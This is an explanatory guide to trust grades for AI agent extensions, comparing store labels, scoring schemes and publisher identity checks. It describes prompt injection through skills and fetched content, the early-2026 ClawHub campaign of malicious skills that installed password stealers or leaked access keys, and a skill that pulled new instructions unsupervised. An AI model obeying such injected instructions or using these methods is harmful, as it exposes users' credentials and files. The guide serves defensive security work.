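# Trust grades for AI extensions: what to check before calling one verified, and what each grade should allow

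## What AI extensions are and what a trust grade has to decide

An AI extension is an add-on that gives an AI agent new instructions, tools or access. An agent is software that takes actions in other systems on a person's behalf, such as reading files or sending email. Third parties write many of these extensions, and users get them from online stores or directly from a code repository. Stores and company administrators then label them unverified, verified, restricted or trusted, and this label is called a trust grade. It matters most to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and decides what it may do.

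### How an agent uses an extension

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) describes a small finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails, extracts the totals and saves the attachments to a shared drive. Suppose someone on that team types, "Add up this month's invoices and file them."

The request goes first to the host, the application that runs the agent, loads its extensions and enforces permissions. The host passes the request to the language model, with a short description of each available extension. The model can only produce text, so to search a mailbox it writes a tool call, which names a tool ("search mail") and the values to give it (a date range, the word "invoice"). The host checks the call against its permissions and runs the tool, which may be the extension's own code. The tool returns a list of emails, and the host adds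 the list to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then writes another call, perhaps to save an attachment, or writes its answer to the user.

Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) describes the same loop in Harness, the host that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in August 2026. The model indicates an action, and Harness carries it out with the tools the user has enabled and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished.

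An extension can therefore enter this loop as code that the host runs or as text that the model takes in. The host is the only software that can block a call before it runs, so a grade that the host doesn't check is just advice to the user.

### Skills, MCP servers, connectors and plugins

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and often scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent loads the full text into its context only when the skill's description looks useful for the task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for communication between hosts and outside software. Its tools have named inputs and set formats, which leave less room for free-form instructions than a skill does.

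"Connector" usually means a ready-made link to an online account, such as a mailbox or shared drive, that the user signs in to once. Many connectors are remote MCP servers.

"Plugin" has no settled meaning. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the ChatGPT Plugins of 2023 and 2024 ran entirely on their providers' servers and could perform only the operations they had declared in advance. DeepSeek's Harness, by contrast, lets a plugin replace almost any part of the host. This includes the sandbox, which keeps running code away from the rest of the computer, so the host cannot rely on the sandbox to confine a plugin that has replaced it.

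| Type | What it adds | Where its code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Written instructions, often with scripts | Wherever the agent runs: the user's own machine or a sandbox |
| MCP server | Tools with defined inputs | The user's machine or a remote server |
| Connector | Access to an online account | Usually a remote server |
| Plugin | Depends on the host: a remote service, a bundle of tools, or a part of the host itself | Depends on the host |

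An extension's risk depends on where it runs as well as on its type, so whoever grades a skill needs to know which host will run it. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local permissions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although Claude Code has since added isolation modes.

### Why an extension differs from an ordinary app

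An extension's documentation can change what the extension does, because the model may follow it, whereas an ordinary app's help page has no effect on the app. Li and colleagues trace the most serious weaknesses of skills partly to the file format, in which a skill consists entirely of instructions and nothing separates instructions from data.

That makes prompt injection possible, which means giving a model text meant to make it follow the text's author instead of the user. The hostile text can be in the extension itself (direct injection) or in a web page, email or forum post that a harmless extension fetches (indirect injection). *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, found that 17.7% of the skills on one large store fetch outside content of this kind. Many of these skills are benign by design, but an attacker can exploit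 them without changing the skill. A review of an extension's files cannot catch text that the extension fetches after the review. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* warns users that an agent may execute commands embedded in content even when they conflict with the task.

An extension also tends to act with the user's own access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a malicious skill can work through sessions in which the agent has already logged in. The agent's request then looks the same to the mail server as one from the user. In Bouzoukas's hypothetical finance team case, someone installs an extension that is meant to reconcile invoices and requests broad access to email and files. A week later, a supplier calls about a confidential attachment that has gone outside the company, and nobody can tell which extension sent it.

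The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The invoice extension needs to read one mail folder and write to one directory, but it doesn't need to send anything. But when the AI security company Lakera studied 221 skills in depth, it found that 70.1% requested broader rights to online accounts than they needed, such as full control of a code repository when they only needed to read it. The 221 came from a pool of 4,310, so the percentage may not hold for the whole store.

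Least privilege is also hard to check from outside. The skill format has a field for declaring capabilities, but the specification provides no enforcement for it. Li and colleagues argue that even when a host confines a skill tightly, nobody can judge whether the limits are right, because skills don't have to declare the capabilities they need.

### Permission, approval and autonomy

A grade can determine three separate things. Permission covers which files, accounts and network addresses an extension may access and which commands it may run. Approval covers when a person must consent to an action before it runs. Autonomy covers whether the extension may take part in work while nobody is present.

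One of these decisions does not determine the others. The finance team might let an extension send email but require a person's consent for each message, and so keep it out of the overnight run, when nobody could consent. A tool that only reads web pages may need no approval during the day, but it deserves more caution at night, because a page with malicious instructions could steer the agent's use of its other tools while nobody is watching.

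Letting a single click approve everything an extension can do is risky. Li and colleagues recount that in December 2025, security researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

A skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how autonomy adds to the problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that it ran unsupervised every few hours and fetched new instructions from Moltbook's website whenever a new version appeared. Whoever controlled that site could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users. Neither a permission list nor a consent screen at installation deals with instructions that change later, when the user isn't watching.

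### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands, change files and use the network. Its store for skills is ClawHub. In early 2026 anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish there, according to the Chinese security company Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. The first malicious skill Antiy traced appeared on 27 January, and seven accounts uploaded 386 more on 31 January.

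The security company Koi then audited every skill on the store. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills to one campaign. The campaign mainly used professional-looking skills with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot scan. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

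The skill package could contain almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one such skill, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool that no antivirus engine had flagged. "The malware is the workflow," VirusTotal concluded. The six skills outside the main campaign included a weather tool that sent out the agent's file of access keys and two market-search tools with a backdoor hidden around line 180 of working code.

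Published totals for the malicious skills run from 76 to 1,184 within the same week.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with a person validating each finding | 341 malicious |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | More than 3,016 skills, through an AI analysis of text and scripts | "Hundreds" with malicious traits, including 314 from one account |
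| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3 February | 3,984 skills from a historical copy of the store | 534 with a critical issue; 76 malicious after manual checks |
| Antiy | 5 February | The store's historical repository | 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts |
| Koi, update | 16 February | A store that had grown past 10,700 skills | 824 malicious |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | The store's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills | 206 malicious; 25,504 suspicious |

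Much of the spread comes from what each team counted. Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed, while Koi's first audit covered what was on offer at the time. Snyk's 76 is a minimum, because its researchers did not have time to check by hand everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted each skill once, however many versions it had. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but their share of the store fell from about 12% to under 8% because the store grew faster. Unit 42 cites a higher share from another security company, Bitdefender, which classified roughly 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks as malicious.

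Flagged and confirmed totals also generally differ a good deal. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of seven stores in which software flagged 620 skills and manual review confirmed 400 of them. Scanners also disagree with one another. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from another store, Skills.sh, and only 33 were rated malicious by all five. A count of malicious skills therefore means little unless readers know which tool produced it and whether a person checked the results.

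Koi's 341 out of 2,857 is the best figure for the state of the store at the start of February, because it covers everything listed then and a person validated each case. Antiy's 1,184 is the better guide to how much the attackers uploaded in total.

Later reports are less clear about what that second number counts. Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" 1,184 skills, and Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) refers to 12 compromised publisher accounts. Antiy itself reported that the attackers registered as developers and uploaded skills they had made themselves. The difference matters for grading because identity checks on publishers would hinder throwaway accounts but do little against an attacker who has stolen the account of a publisher in good standing.

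The harm is less certain than the number of skills. Tencent reports 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Direct counts are far smaller, though each covers only part of the campaign. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads for 60 packages that were still available, and Lakera counted at least 12,559 for 44 skills. Download counts are also a poor measure of victims because publishers can inflate them.

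ClawHub removed skills and added automated screening, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Li and colleagues cite another campaign in July 2026 that used skills to steal cloud credentials and other keys from developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations.

### How large the stores are

Tencent reports that ClawHub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and held nearly 50,000 by April. Koc and colleagues put the count at 67,453 at the end of May. Theirs is the most reliable figure because two of them, including the lead author, work at the foundation behind OpenClaw. Skills.sh had at least 27,111 skills, the number included in the scanner comparison. Li and colleagues estimate that all community marketplaces together hold hundreds of thousands of skills, and say that the major marketplaces require no security review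 before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer extensions for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, but reliable counts for those are hard to find.

DeepSeek has not yet opened the plugin store that several outlets reported on in November 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) describes it as a plan, and so does IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness*, the Chinese report of the company's announcement on 5 November. On its Harness page, DeepSeek invites developers into a "plugin ecosystem" but lists no official store. Exame wrote on 9 November that the store had no launch date.

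About 35,000 plugins are already in circulation. According to the Chinese report, some 60% of active users have made or installed at least one. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* says 60% have built one, which looks like a translation error. It also reports DeepSeek's caution that the plugins vary in sophistication.

Koi judged that manual review could not keep up once a store passed 2,000 skills, and ClawHub is now more than thirty times that size. Most extensions will probably never get a careful human review, so the rules for unverified extensions will apply to most of what people can install.

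## Defining the four grades and wording the labels

A grade is useful only if it means the same thing to the person who assigns it and the person who reads it. But current stores use "verified" for an identity check in one place and a quality test in another, and "restricted" can describe an extension with unusually few powers or unusually many. The definitions below give each word one meaning.

| Grade | Meaning | Who may assign it | Evidence required | What it leaves open |
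|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody accountable has examined this version | The host, automatically, when it finds no review record | None | Whether the extension is harmful |
| Verified | A reviewer has identified the publisher, and this exact version passed a stated review | A named reviewer who is independent of the publisher | An identity check and a dated review record | Later versions, content fetched from outside, and anything the review did not cover |
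| Restricted | The extension may run only with a narrowed set of powers | The store or the operator | A written reason: a sensitive power or an unresolved finding | Whether anyone has done anything wrong |
| Trusted | The operator has chosen to give a verified extension wider latitude | The operator only | A current "verified" grade and a recorded decision | Whether it suits another operator or another task |

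"This exact version" means the files whose cryptographic hash the reviewer recorded. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the files change, and the grade applies only to files with that hash.

Suppose version 1.4.2 of the finance team's invoice extension appears on a store, where it starts out unverified. A store reviewer confirms who publishes it, examines its files and marks this version verified. The finance team then restricts it to one mail folder because the mailbox also holds bank details. Another team with nothing sensitive in its mailbox might trust the same version and let it work more freely.

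"Unverified" should be the default, and a digital signature alone should not change it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that a signature shows only that some signer endorsed the files at some point. It is no evidence that the skill behaves as described.

### Findings and decisions

"Unverified" and "verified" describe what is known about the extension, which is the same for everyone who installs that version. "Restricted" and "trusted" are decisions about its use, and two careful operators can decide differently about identical files. The four grades therefore don't form a single ranking. A payments connector might pass every review and still stay restricted permanently because it can move money.

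A host should store the finding and the decision in separate fields. The finding is either verified or unverified, and the decision is none, restricted or trusted. Of the six combinations, the definitions rule out only an extension that is both unverified and trusted, so an operator who wants to trust an in-house script must first have someone examine it and put their name to the result. A screen with room for only a few words can show both fields together, as in "Restricted, verified 12 November".

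Hermes, an AI agent made by Nous Research, partly separates the two. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, each skill gets a trust level based on its source and a separate verdict from a security scan. The "trusted" level covers listed repositories, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and skills from these repositories face a more permissive policy than community skills. Users can override milder findings in community skills, but not a "dangerous" verdict.

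However, the Hermes developers decide what is "trusted" for all their users, and adding a repository to the list requires changing the program's code. Hermes also lets a user "trust" a software project on their own computer, and then loads the skills stored in it. This second use is closer to the definition above because the operator makes the decision, but it also covers whatever the project contains later, so Hermes rescans each of these skills whenever its content changes.

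### What stores mean by "verified"

Nous Research's *Plugin Catalog* marks a plugin "verified" after an identity check, in which the company confirms that the plugin comes from the business whose product it connects to. A person reviews every plugin in the catalog, including those marked "community", so users learn nothing more about the code from the "verified" label.

Anthropic uses "verified" in a different sense for its connectors. It has tested a Verified connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and the connector met the company's directory policy when reviewed. For plugins, Anthropic says the "Anthropic Verified" badge means additional review for quality and safety. Anthropic therefore uses the same word for two reviews that it describes differently, and only the plugin description mentions safety.

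The directory policy does contain rules that matter for security. Anthropic bars instructional software, such as skills, from telling Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources, and it bars hidden or encoded instructions. The Moltbook skill, which downloaded new instructions every few hours, would break the rule on outside sources. Developers must also give verified contact details. But the owner of a remote server can change it the day after the review, so meeting the policy "at the time of review" is weak evidence that the server still complies.

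*Where can I find verified and security-scanned AI plugins?* (2026), HOL's guide to a public registry of plugins for several hosts, gives a third meaning. In that registry, owner verification shows that the publisher has claimed the listing.

All of these checks are worth doing, but a user who learns what "verified" means in one store will misread it in the next. A store that has confirmed only the publisher's identity should use the label "publisher confirmed", and one that has run only a scanner should use "scanned". "Verified" should require both an identified publisher and a review of the version on offer.

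### Three meanings of "restricted"

The most direct meaning is limited powers. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft for AGTP, a proposed network protocol for AI agents, uses the term this way. If an agent's owner claims to belong to an organisation but offers no cryptographic proof, the agent may do little more than query documents and knowledge bases until the owner supplies stronger proof of identity.

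Google uses "restricted" in the opposite way. Outside apps request access to a Google account through "scopes", which are named permissions under the sign-in standard OAuth. Google calls the most sensitive scopes "restricted", including the one for reading a user's Gmail messages. Public apps generally need Google's approval to use these scopes, and some also need a paid outside assessment. An app that holds a restricted scope therefore has more power than most apps and has usually passed more checks.

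The third meaning is quarantine, where the extension doesn't run at all. Hermes does this with a project skill that its scanner rates as dangerous. The skill disappears from the agent's list, and Hermes won't load it even when the user asks for it by name. Nous Research also uses "quarantined" for files still waiting for their first scan, so even this narrower word doesn't always mean that a scan found a problem.

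An administrator who sees only "restricted" can't tell which of these meanings applies. The word should be kept for limited powers, because the host can then act on it by running the extension with less access. Google's meaning applies to the permission rather than the extension, so a label can call reading mail a "sensitive power" and record who approved it. An extension that must not run should be marked "blocked" or "quarantined".

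Even in its narrow sense, "restricted" needs a reason beside it. "Restricted because it can make payments" may be permanent and implies no fault, whereas "Restricted because of an unresolved finding" means someone needs to investigate.

### Published schemes compared

Most published schemes also have three or four levels, but the levels measure different things.

Metere's levels grade skills by the evidence about their behaviour. An "unverified" skill comes with no claim. For a "declared" skill, a signer the operator recognises has examined the content and attests that the skill's effects stay within its declared capabilities, the powers it lists as needed. A "tested" skill has also passed a behavioural test under attack. The "formal" level requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within those capabilities, and Metere calls this level aspirational.

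Each signer also has a maximum level. If a signer authorised only up to "declared" marks a skill "tested", the host refuses to load the skill. That rule is worth copying because it lets the host check whether a signer was allowed to assign a grade.

Other schemes measure how much freedom the agent has. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tiers of access. In the first, the agent sees only the skill's name and description. In the second, it can also read the instructions. In the third, it can act under supervision, and in the fourth, it can act without approval for each step. Unless the host blocks tool calls in the second tier, the instructions can lead the agent to act anyway, which makes that tier much the same as the third.

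*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a similar scale for companies. At "shadow" the agent only drafts an action, and at "assist" a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person checks a sample, while at "full" it acts freely and people audit the records later. An operator can't learn from either scale what anyone found in the code. An agent might run a poorly reviewed skill at the highest level because somebody set it there.

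Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, grades by origin. In December 2025 it introduced "known publisher" and "community" marks in its catalog of MCP servers (Docker, 2025). It reviews code from both. Hood's tiers also concern identity, though they apply to agents rather than extensions. The owner of a "verified" agent has proved control of a web domain, entered the agent's founding record in a public log, or combined domain control with proof of a blockchain address. Hood's current draft, dated 30 October 2026, is one author's submission and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards.

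*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence into a number and converts it into one of four levels.

| Scheme | What gets the grade | Levels, lowest first | What a higher level reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metere | A skill | Unverified, declared, tested, formal | Stronger evidence about behaviour |
| Jiang and colleagues | A skill | Metadata only, instruction access, supervised execution, autonomous execution | More freedom to act |
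| *The Agentic Company OS* | A skill | Shadow, assist, autonomous-sampled, full | Less human checking |
| Bhardwaj | A skill version | L0 unsigned, L1 signed, L2 community verified, L3 formally verified | A higher combined score |
| Docker | An MCP server, by its publisher | Community, known publisher | A recognised origin |
| Hood | An agent | Experimental, org-asserted, verified | Stronger proof of identity |
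| Nous Research, plugins | A plugin | Community, verified, official | A confirmed company, or Nous itself |
| Anthropic, connectors | A connector | Custom, community, verified | More review by Anthropic |

Levels from different rows can't be converted into one another. "Verified" in Hood's scheme could describe an agent whose code nobody has read, while Metere's "declared" means a named person examined the content. Operators who import extensions from several stores should record each extension's original label and its date, then assign their own grade.

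### Fixed grades or a trust score

A score can show how much extensions differ in trustworthiness. Bhardwaj argues that labelling skills only safe or unsafe is too coarse when they range from anonymous uploads to formally checked packages from known organisations. A score also lets software compare options, for example by choosing the set of compatible versions with the highest minimum score. It also rewards publishers for each improvement, since Bhardwaj proves that new positive evidence never lowers a skill's score.

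The score uses four signals, each between 0 and 1:

- Provenance (P) is 0 for an unsigned skill from an anonymous author and 1 for an organisation that has a verified identity, signs its work and lets others reproduce the build.
- Behaviour (B) is 0 if static analysis, which examines files without running them, detects a critical violation of the declared capabilities, and 1 if it finds nothing.
- Community (C) reflects usage, age, reviews and reported issues.
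- History (H) reflects past vulnerabilities and security incidents.

With the default weights, the formula is:

Score = 0.3P + 0.3B + 0.2C + 0.2H

A score below 0.25 gives L0, from 0.25 gives L1, from 0.50 gives L2, and 0.75 or more gives L3.

Suppose a well-known company publishes an invoice extension. It has a perfect publisher record, wide use and no past incidents, but the analysis has found a critical violation, such as code that sends files to an address the extension never declared. Its score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70. That puts it in L2, "community verified", although Bhardwaj's description of L2 includes passing basic behavioural analysis.

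| Hypothetical extension | P | B | C | H | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known publisher, critical violation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | L2, community verified |
| Known publisher, very weak code review | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | L3, formally verified |
| Anonymous newcomer, no findings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | L2, community verified |

The weak review in the middle row gets the scheme's highest label. The newcomer gets "community verified" with no community and no signature, if an empty record counts as clean. Many of the ClawHub attackers' skills would have looked much like this newcomer, because their packages contained little or no malicious code.

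The weighted sum causes this. Provenance and behaviour have equal weights, so each point of publisher reputation makes up for a point lost in the code review. Hood's June 2026 draft warns against this and recommends that a low mark on certain signals, including provenance, should dominate the result even when the others are high. Bhardwaj's guarantee would largely still hold after such a change. If the score were the lowest of the four signals, new positive evidence still could not reduce it, and the extension with the critical violation would get 0.

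Bhardwaj does apply a weakest-link rule to dependencies, the other skills that a skill needs. The formula multiplies the skill's own score by the lowest score among its dependencies. If the extension with a score of 0.70 depends on a skill with a score of 0.60, its effective score is 0.42, and it falls to L1. A scheme with fixed grades can apply the same idea without arithmetic by calling an extension verified only if everything it installs is also verified.

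The score also decays when a publisher stops issuing updates. It is multiplied by e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of days since the last update, so it halves about every 69 days. Bhardwaj justifies this by saying that neglected packages tend to accumulate unpatched vulnerabilities. But a perfect score of 1 drops out of L3 after 29 days, and after 139 days the skill is in L0, which Bhardwaj names "unsigned", even though its signature is still valid. An update resets t after a new evaluation. This pressures publishers to change working code, and every change needs another review. A visible review date and an expiry date would be a more honest way to handle ageing.

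Metere prefers fixed levels because an agent could talk its way up a continuous scale, and because people can audit and revoke a discrete decision in one step. The first risk exists only if the agent can influence its own score. *The Agentic Company OS* prevents this by barring AI agents from writing to the trust field, and it records every change in a version history. The auditing argument is stronger, because people can trace who marked an extension verified and why, but often can't explain a score such as 0.76.

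A score with two decimal places also suggests more precision than scanners like ClawHub's can supply. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners that ClawHub runs on its skills. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had rated, or 38%. Two security specialists then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Measured against their final judgements, the most sensitive scanner caught about 61% of the skills that needed a closer look, and the least sensitive caught about 22%. Those rates describe a pool of only 276 skills and may not hold for the whole store.

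A score is a reasonable way to sort search results or decide which extensions to review first. Permissions should depend on a fixed grade, which an extension gets by passing each required check separately.

### One label or several marks

A single label is easy to read, and a host can turn it directly into a rule, but it doesn't show which check failed. With separate marks for identity, review and powers, a user could see that a known company published the invoice extension, that nobody has reviewed the latest version, and that the extension can send email.

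One problem with separate marks is that people may count them instead of reading them. Xiong and Zhang point out that a visible field shows only that the field exists. A scan status, for instance, is not evidence that a person looked at the skill. Marks that depend on users are also usually empty, since 77.86% of the ClawHub listings in Xiong and Zhang's study had neither a star nor a comment. These marks can also be faked. According to Jiang and colleagues, ClawHub's most-downloaded skill had nine vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and had risen in the rankings through 4,000 faked downloads.

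The marks should be stored separately, with one headline derived from them by a fixed rule. "Verified" appears only if the extension has passed both the identity check and the review. Stars and downloads don't count towards it. The list of powers appears next to the headline at installation, because a verified extension that can send email still deserves more thought than one that can only read a calendar.

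### Grading the publisher, the extension or the tool

Grading publishers takes little work because one decision covers everything a company releases, which matters when a store holds tens of thousands of extensions. But a company's grade would also cover an attacker who has stolen its account, and honest companies make mistakes. Docker reports that its AI reviewers found nothing malicious in the projects they scanned, but they did find logic errors with security implications. Docker is therefore right to review the code as well as mark the publisher.

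Grading each tool separately is the most precise option. A mail connector might offer "search" and "send", but only "send" can leak a file. *The Agentic Company OS* makes a similar argument about agents. On the same call, a sales agent can qualify a customer by itself but can only draft contract terms. A single grade for the whole agent would either give it too much freedom with contracts or make it too slow with routine questions.

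The tools in one extension often share the same program and the same login. If the program is malicious, calling even its harmless-looking search tool can run the harmful code. Some Hermes plugins have a desktop part, which Nous Research says runs inside the app with no sandbox and can do anything the app can. A "low risk" mark on one tool in such a plugin would not show whether the tool is safe to use.

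The finding should therefore apply to one version of the whole extension, and permissions should apply to its individual tools. The publisher's identity is one piece of evidence for the finding. Anthropic warns that community plugins may install unverified third-party software, so a bundle should be graded no higher than its lowest-graded part.

### How people read badges

The most relevant research is on phone apps, social media and web browsers. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions screen when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

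Check marks are not much clearer. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 299 people in the United States about verification on Twitter after the company changed its rules. More than half misunderstood the requirements for a blue check mark, and more than 80% misunderstood the new gold and grey ones. The blue check mark looked the same after its meaning changed, as the label "verified" does when an extension store redefines it.

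For *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues ran a large field experiment in the Chrome browser, removing the indicator that showed a website owner's verified legal identity. Most measures of user behaviour stayed the same.

A badge can attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with the best-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman's explanation is that the seal was easy to get, so dubious sites had the most to gain from it.

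These studies did not test labels on AI extensions, and an administrator choosing software for a company may read more carefully than someone installing a phone app. The findings are still a good reason for the host to enforce the grade, so that even a user who ignores the badge gets the safer settings.

### Disclaimers and a sample label

Stores attach warnings to their labels, some much more informative than others. HOL repeats throughout its guide that a scan does not guarantee safety. More usefully, it adds that its public scanner relies on static checks and does not attempt live attacks. It also explains that "missing fields are not a hidden pass".

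Anthropic tells users that it performs only basic automated review on most plugins, that there are limits to what it can review, and that they should "only install plugins from developers you trust". The advice is fair but hard to follow, since many users look at the badge because they don't know the developer.

Anthropic says its connector labels affect some features, such as whether a connector can show embedded web pages, but that a Community connector's tools have the same access as any other connector's once the user has connected it. On a second help page, Anthropic writes less exactly that a directory listing does not change what a connector can do. Users need to know whether a label limits anything, so a store should state this in one place and keep it consistent.

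Nous Research has the clearest disclaimer of the four stores because it states both what the review covered and what it didn't. It says a person looked at one exact version, reviewers checked the declared capabilities, and the plugin met the submission rules. It also says the listing "is not a security audit" and doesn't apply to any other version of the code.

A full label can follow the same pattern. This one is for the imaginary invoice extension:

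| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | Verified |
| Version | Invoice Sorter 1.4.2, hash beginning 7c1e 09ab |
| Publisher | Northgate Tools Ltd. The store confirmed its company registration and web domain on 10 November 2026. |
| Checked | R. Osei of the store's review team read all instructions and scripts and compared them with the declared capabilities on 12 November 2026. |
| Not checked | The publisher's remote server, the content of emails the extension reads, and any other version |
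| Powers requested | Read mail, save files |
| Decision | Restricted by the finance team on 16 November 2026. It may read the "Invoices" folder and save to one directory. |
| Reason | The mailbox also contains bank details. |
| Next review | 12 May 2027, or when the version changes |

Few people will read the full record before installing an extension, so the store page needs a shorter form: "Verified: version 1.4.2, files reviewed by the store on 12 November 2026. Remote server not checked." The full record should be one click away, in a format the host can parse.

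Words such as "safe" and "secure" don't belong in either form, because no reviewer can promise safety or security for software that takes in new text every time it runs. A label that uses "approved" should also state who approved the extension and for what. If nobody carried out a check, the label should show "not checked" in that field, because a blank is too easy to mistake for a pass.

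## Confirming who publishes the extension

The store in the invoice example confirmed the company registration and web domain of Invoice Sorter's publisher, Northgate Tools Ltd, before marking the extension verified. A store can also check who controls the source repository and whether a cryptographic signature matches the files. An impostor who fails one of these checks may still pass another.

| Check | What a pass proves | How an impostor could still pass |
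|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Someone presented valid details for this person or company | Stolen details, or a company with a similar name |
| Web domain | The publisher controls this domain now | A lookalike domain |
| Source repository | The submitter's account can change this repository | A stolen access token or an abandoned account name |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed these exact files | A stolen key, or a key issued to a false identity |

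### Legal identity

OpenAI requires an identity check for every plugin in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers who publish under their own name must complete individual verification, and those who use a business name must complete business verification. OpenAI rejects submissions under an unverified name and displays the verified name in the directory.

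Impostors who obtained Microsoft's "verified publisher" badge in 2022 passed the check under one name and showed users another. For example, a publisher might pass as "Acme Holdings LLC" and then appear to users as "Acme LLC", a name very close to a real company's. The badge appears when an outside app asks for access to a user's Microsoft account. Proofpoint's *The Dangerous Consequences of Threat Actors Abusing Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status* describes three malicious apps from three publishers, first seen on 6 December 2022. In two cases, Microsoft granted the badge one day after the attackers created the app.

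All three apps could read mail, and one could also send it. In most cases the access could last more than a year without further action by the user. Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023) confirms that the attackers stole email, mainly from customers in the UK and Ireland. Microsoft disabled the apps and tightened its vetting. Neither company gives the number of victims.

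Stricter vetting can fail too. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that had been signing other criminals' malware since at least May 2025. The group used certificates from Microsoft's signing service, which requires detailed identity validation. Microsoft believes the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Microsoft had revoked more than 1,000 of the group's certificates by the time it disrupted the group's operation in May 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) adds that the group opened hundreds of fraudulent accounts and that the attacks infected thousands of machines.

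Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars for signed malware, which roughly indicates how much the identity check hindered them. The ClawHub attackers needed only free, week-old GitHub accounts. A legal identity check probably hinders cheap mass uploads more than it hinders well-funded criminals.

### Control of a web domain

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a typical domain check for plugins that use a remote MCP server. OpenAI gives the developer a token, and the developer serves that exact text at a fixed path on the server's hostname or an eligible parent domain. If OpenAI finds the token there, the developer evidently controls what that domain serves. Switching to a server on another hostname later requires a new plugin and a new review, so the proof still applies to the server that users reach.

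The official MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers still in preview, ties each server's name to proof of who publishes it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher creates a key pair, puts the public key in its domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs a login request with the private key. The owner of example.com can publish only under names that begin with "com.example". Because the registry accepts any valid key it finds in the domain's records, a publisher whose key has been stolen must delete the old record as well as add a new one.

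A domain check can't show that the domain belongs to the company the user has in mind. The impostors in the Microsoft case registered domains that resembled the real companies' domains, including two that ended in ".events". They also linked to the real companies' terms of service, which anyone can do. An attacker could register a domain similar to Northgate's and pass OpenAI's token test with it.

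OpenAI requires the web pages in a listing to identify the same publisher as the submission, but an attacker can write any name on a page they control. So the reviewer should start from a record the applicant didn't supply, such as the official company register, and use the contact details there to ask whether the domain and the submission are genuine.

### Control of the source repository

Anthropic takes plugins from GitHub and checks that the submitter's connected GitHub account can push changes to the repository. It repeats the check when the submitter publishes or relists the plugin or turns on automatic publishing. Repeating it is sensible because people leave projects and lose their access.

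However, push access is weaker evidence than ownership. A project may give it to dozens of contributors. Anthropic lets the submitter choose which branch of the repository the directory follows, so a contributor could in principle submit a branch that the project's owners have never approved. If that contributor's organisation submits first, Anthropic's portal rejects the same folder when the owners submit it later, and they then have to email Anthropic.

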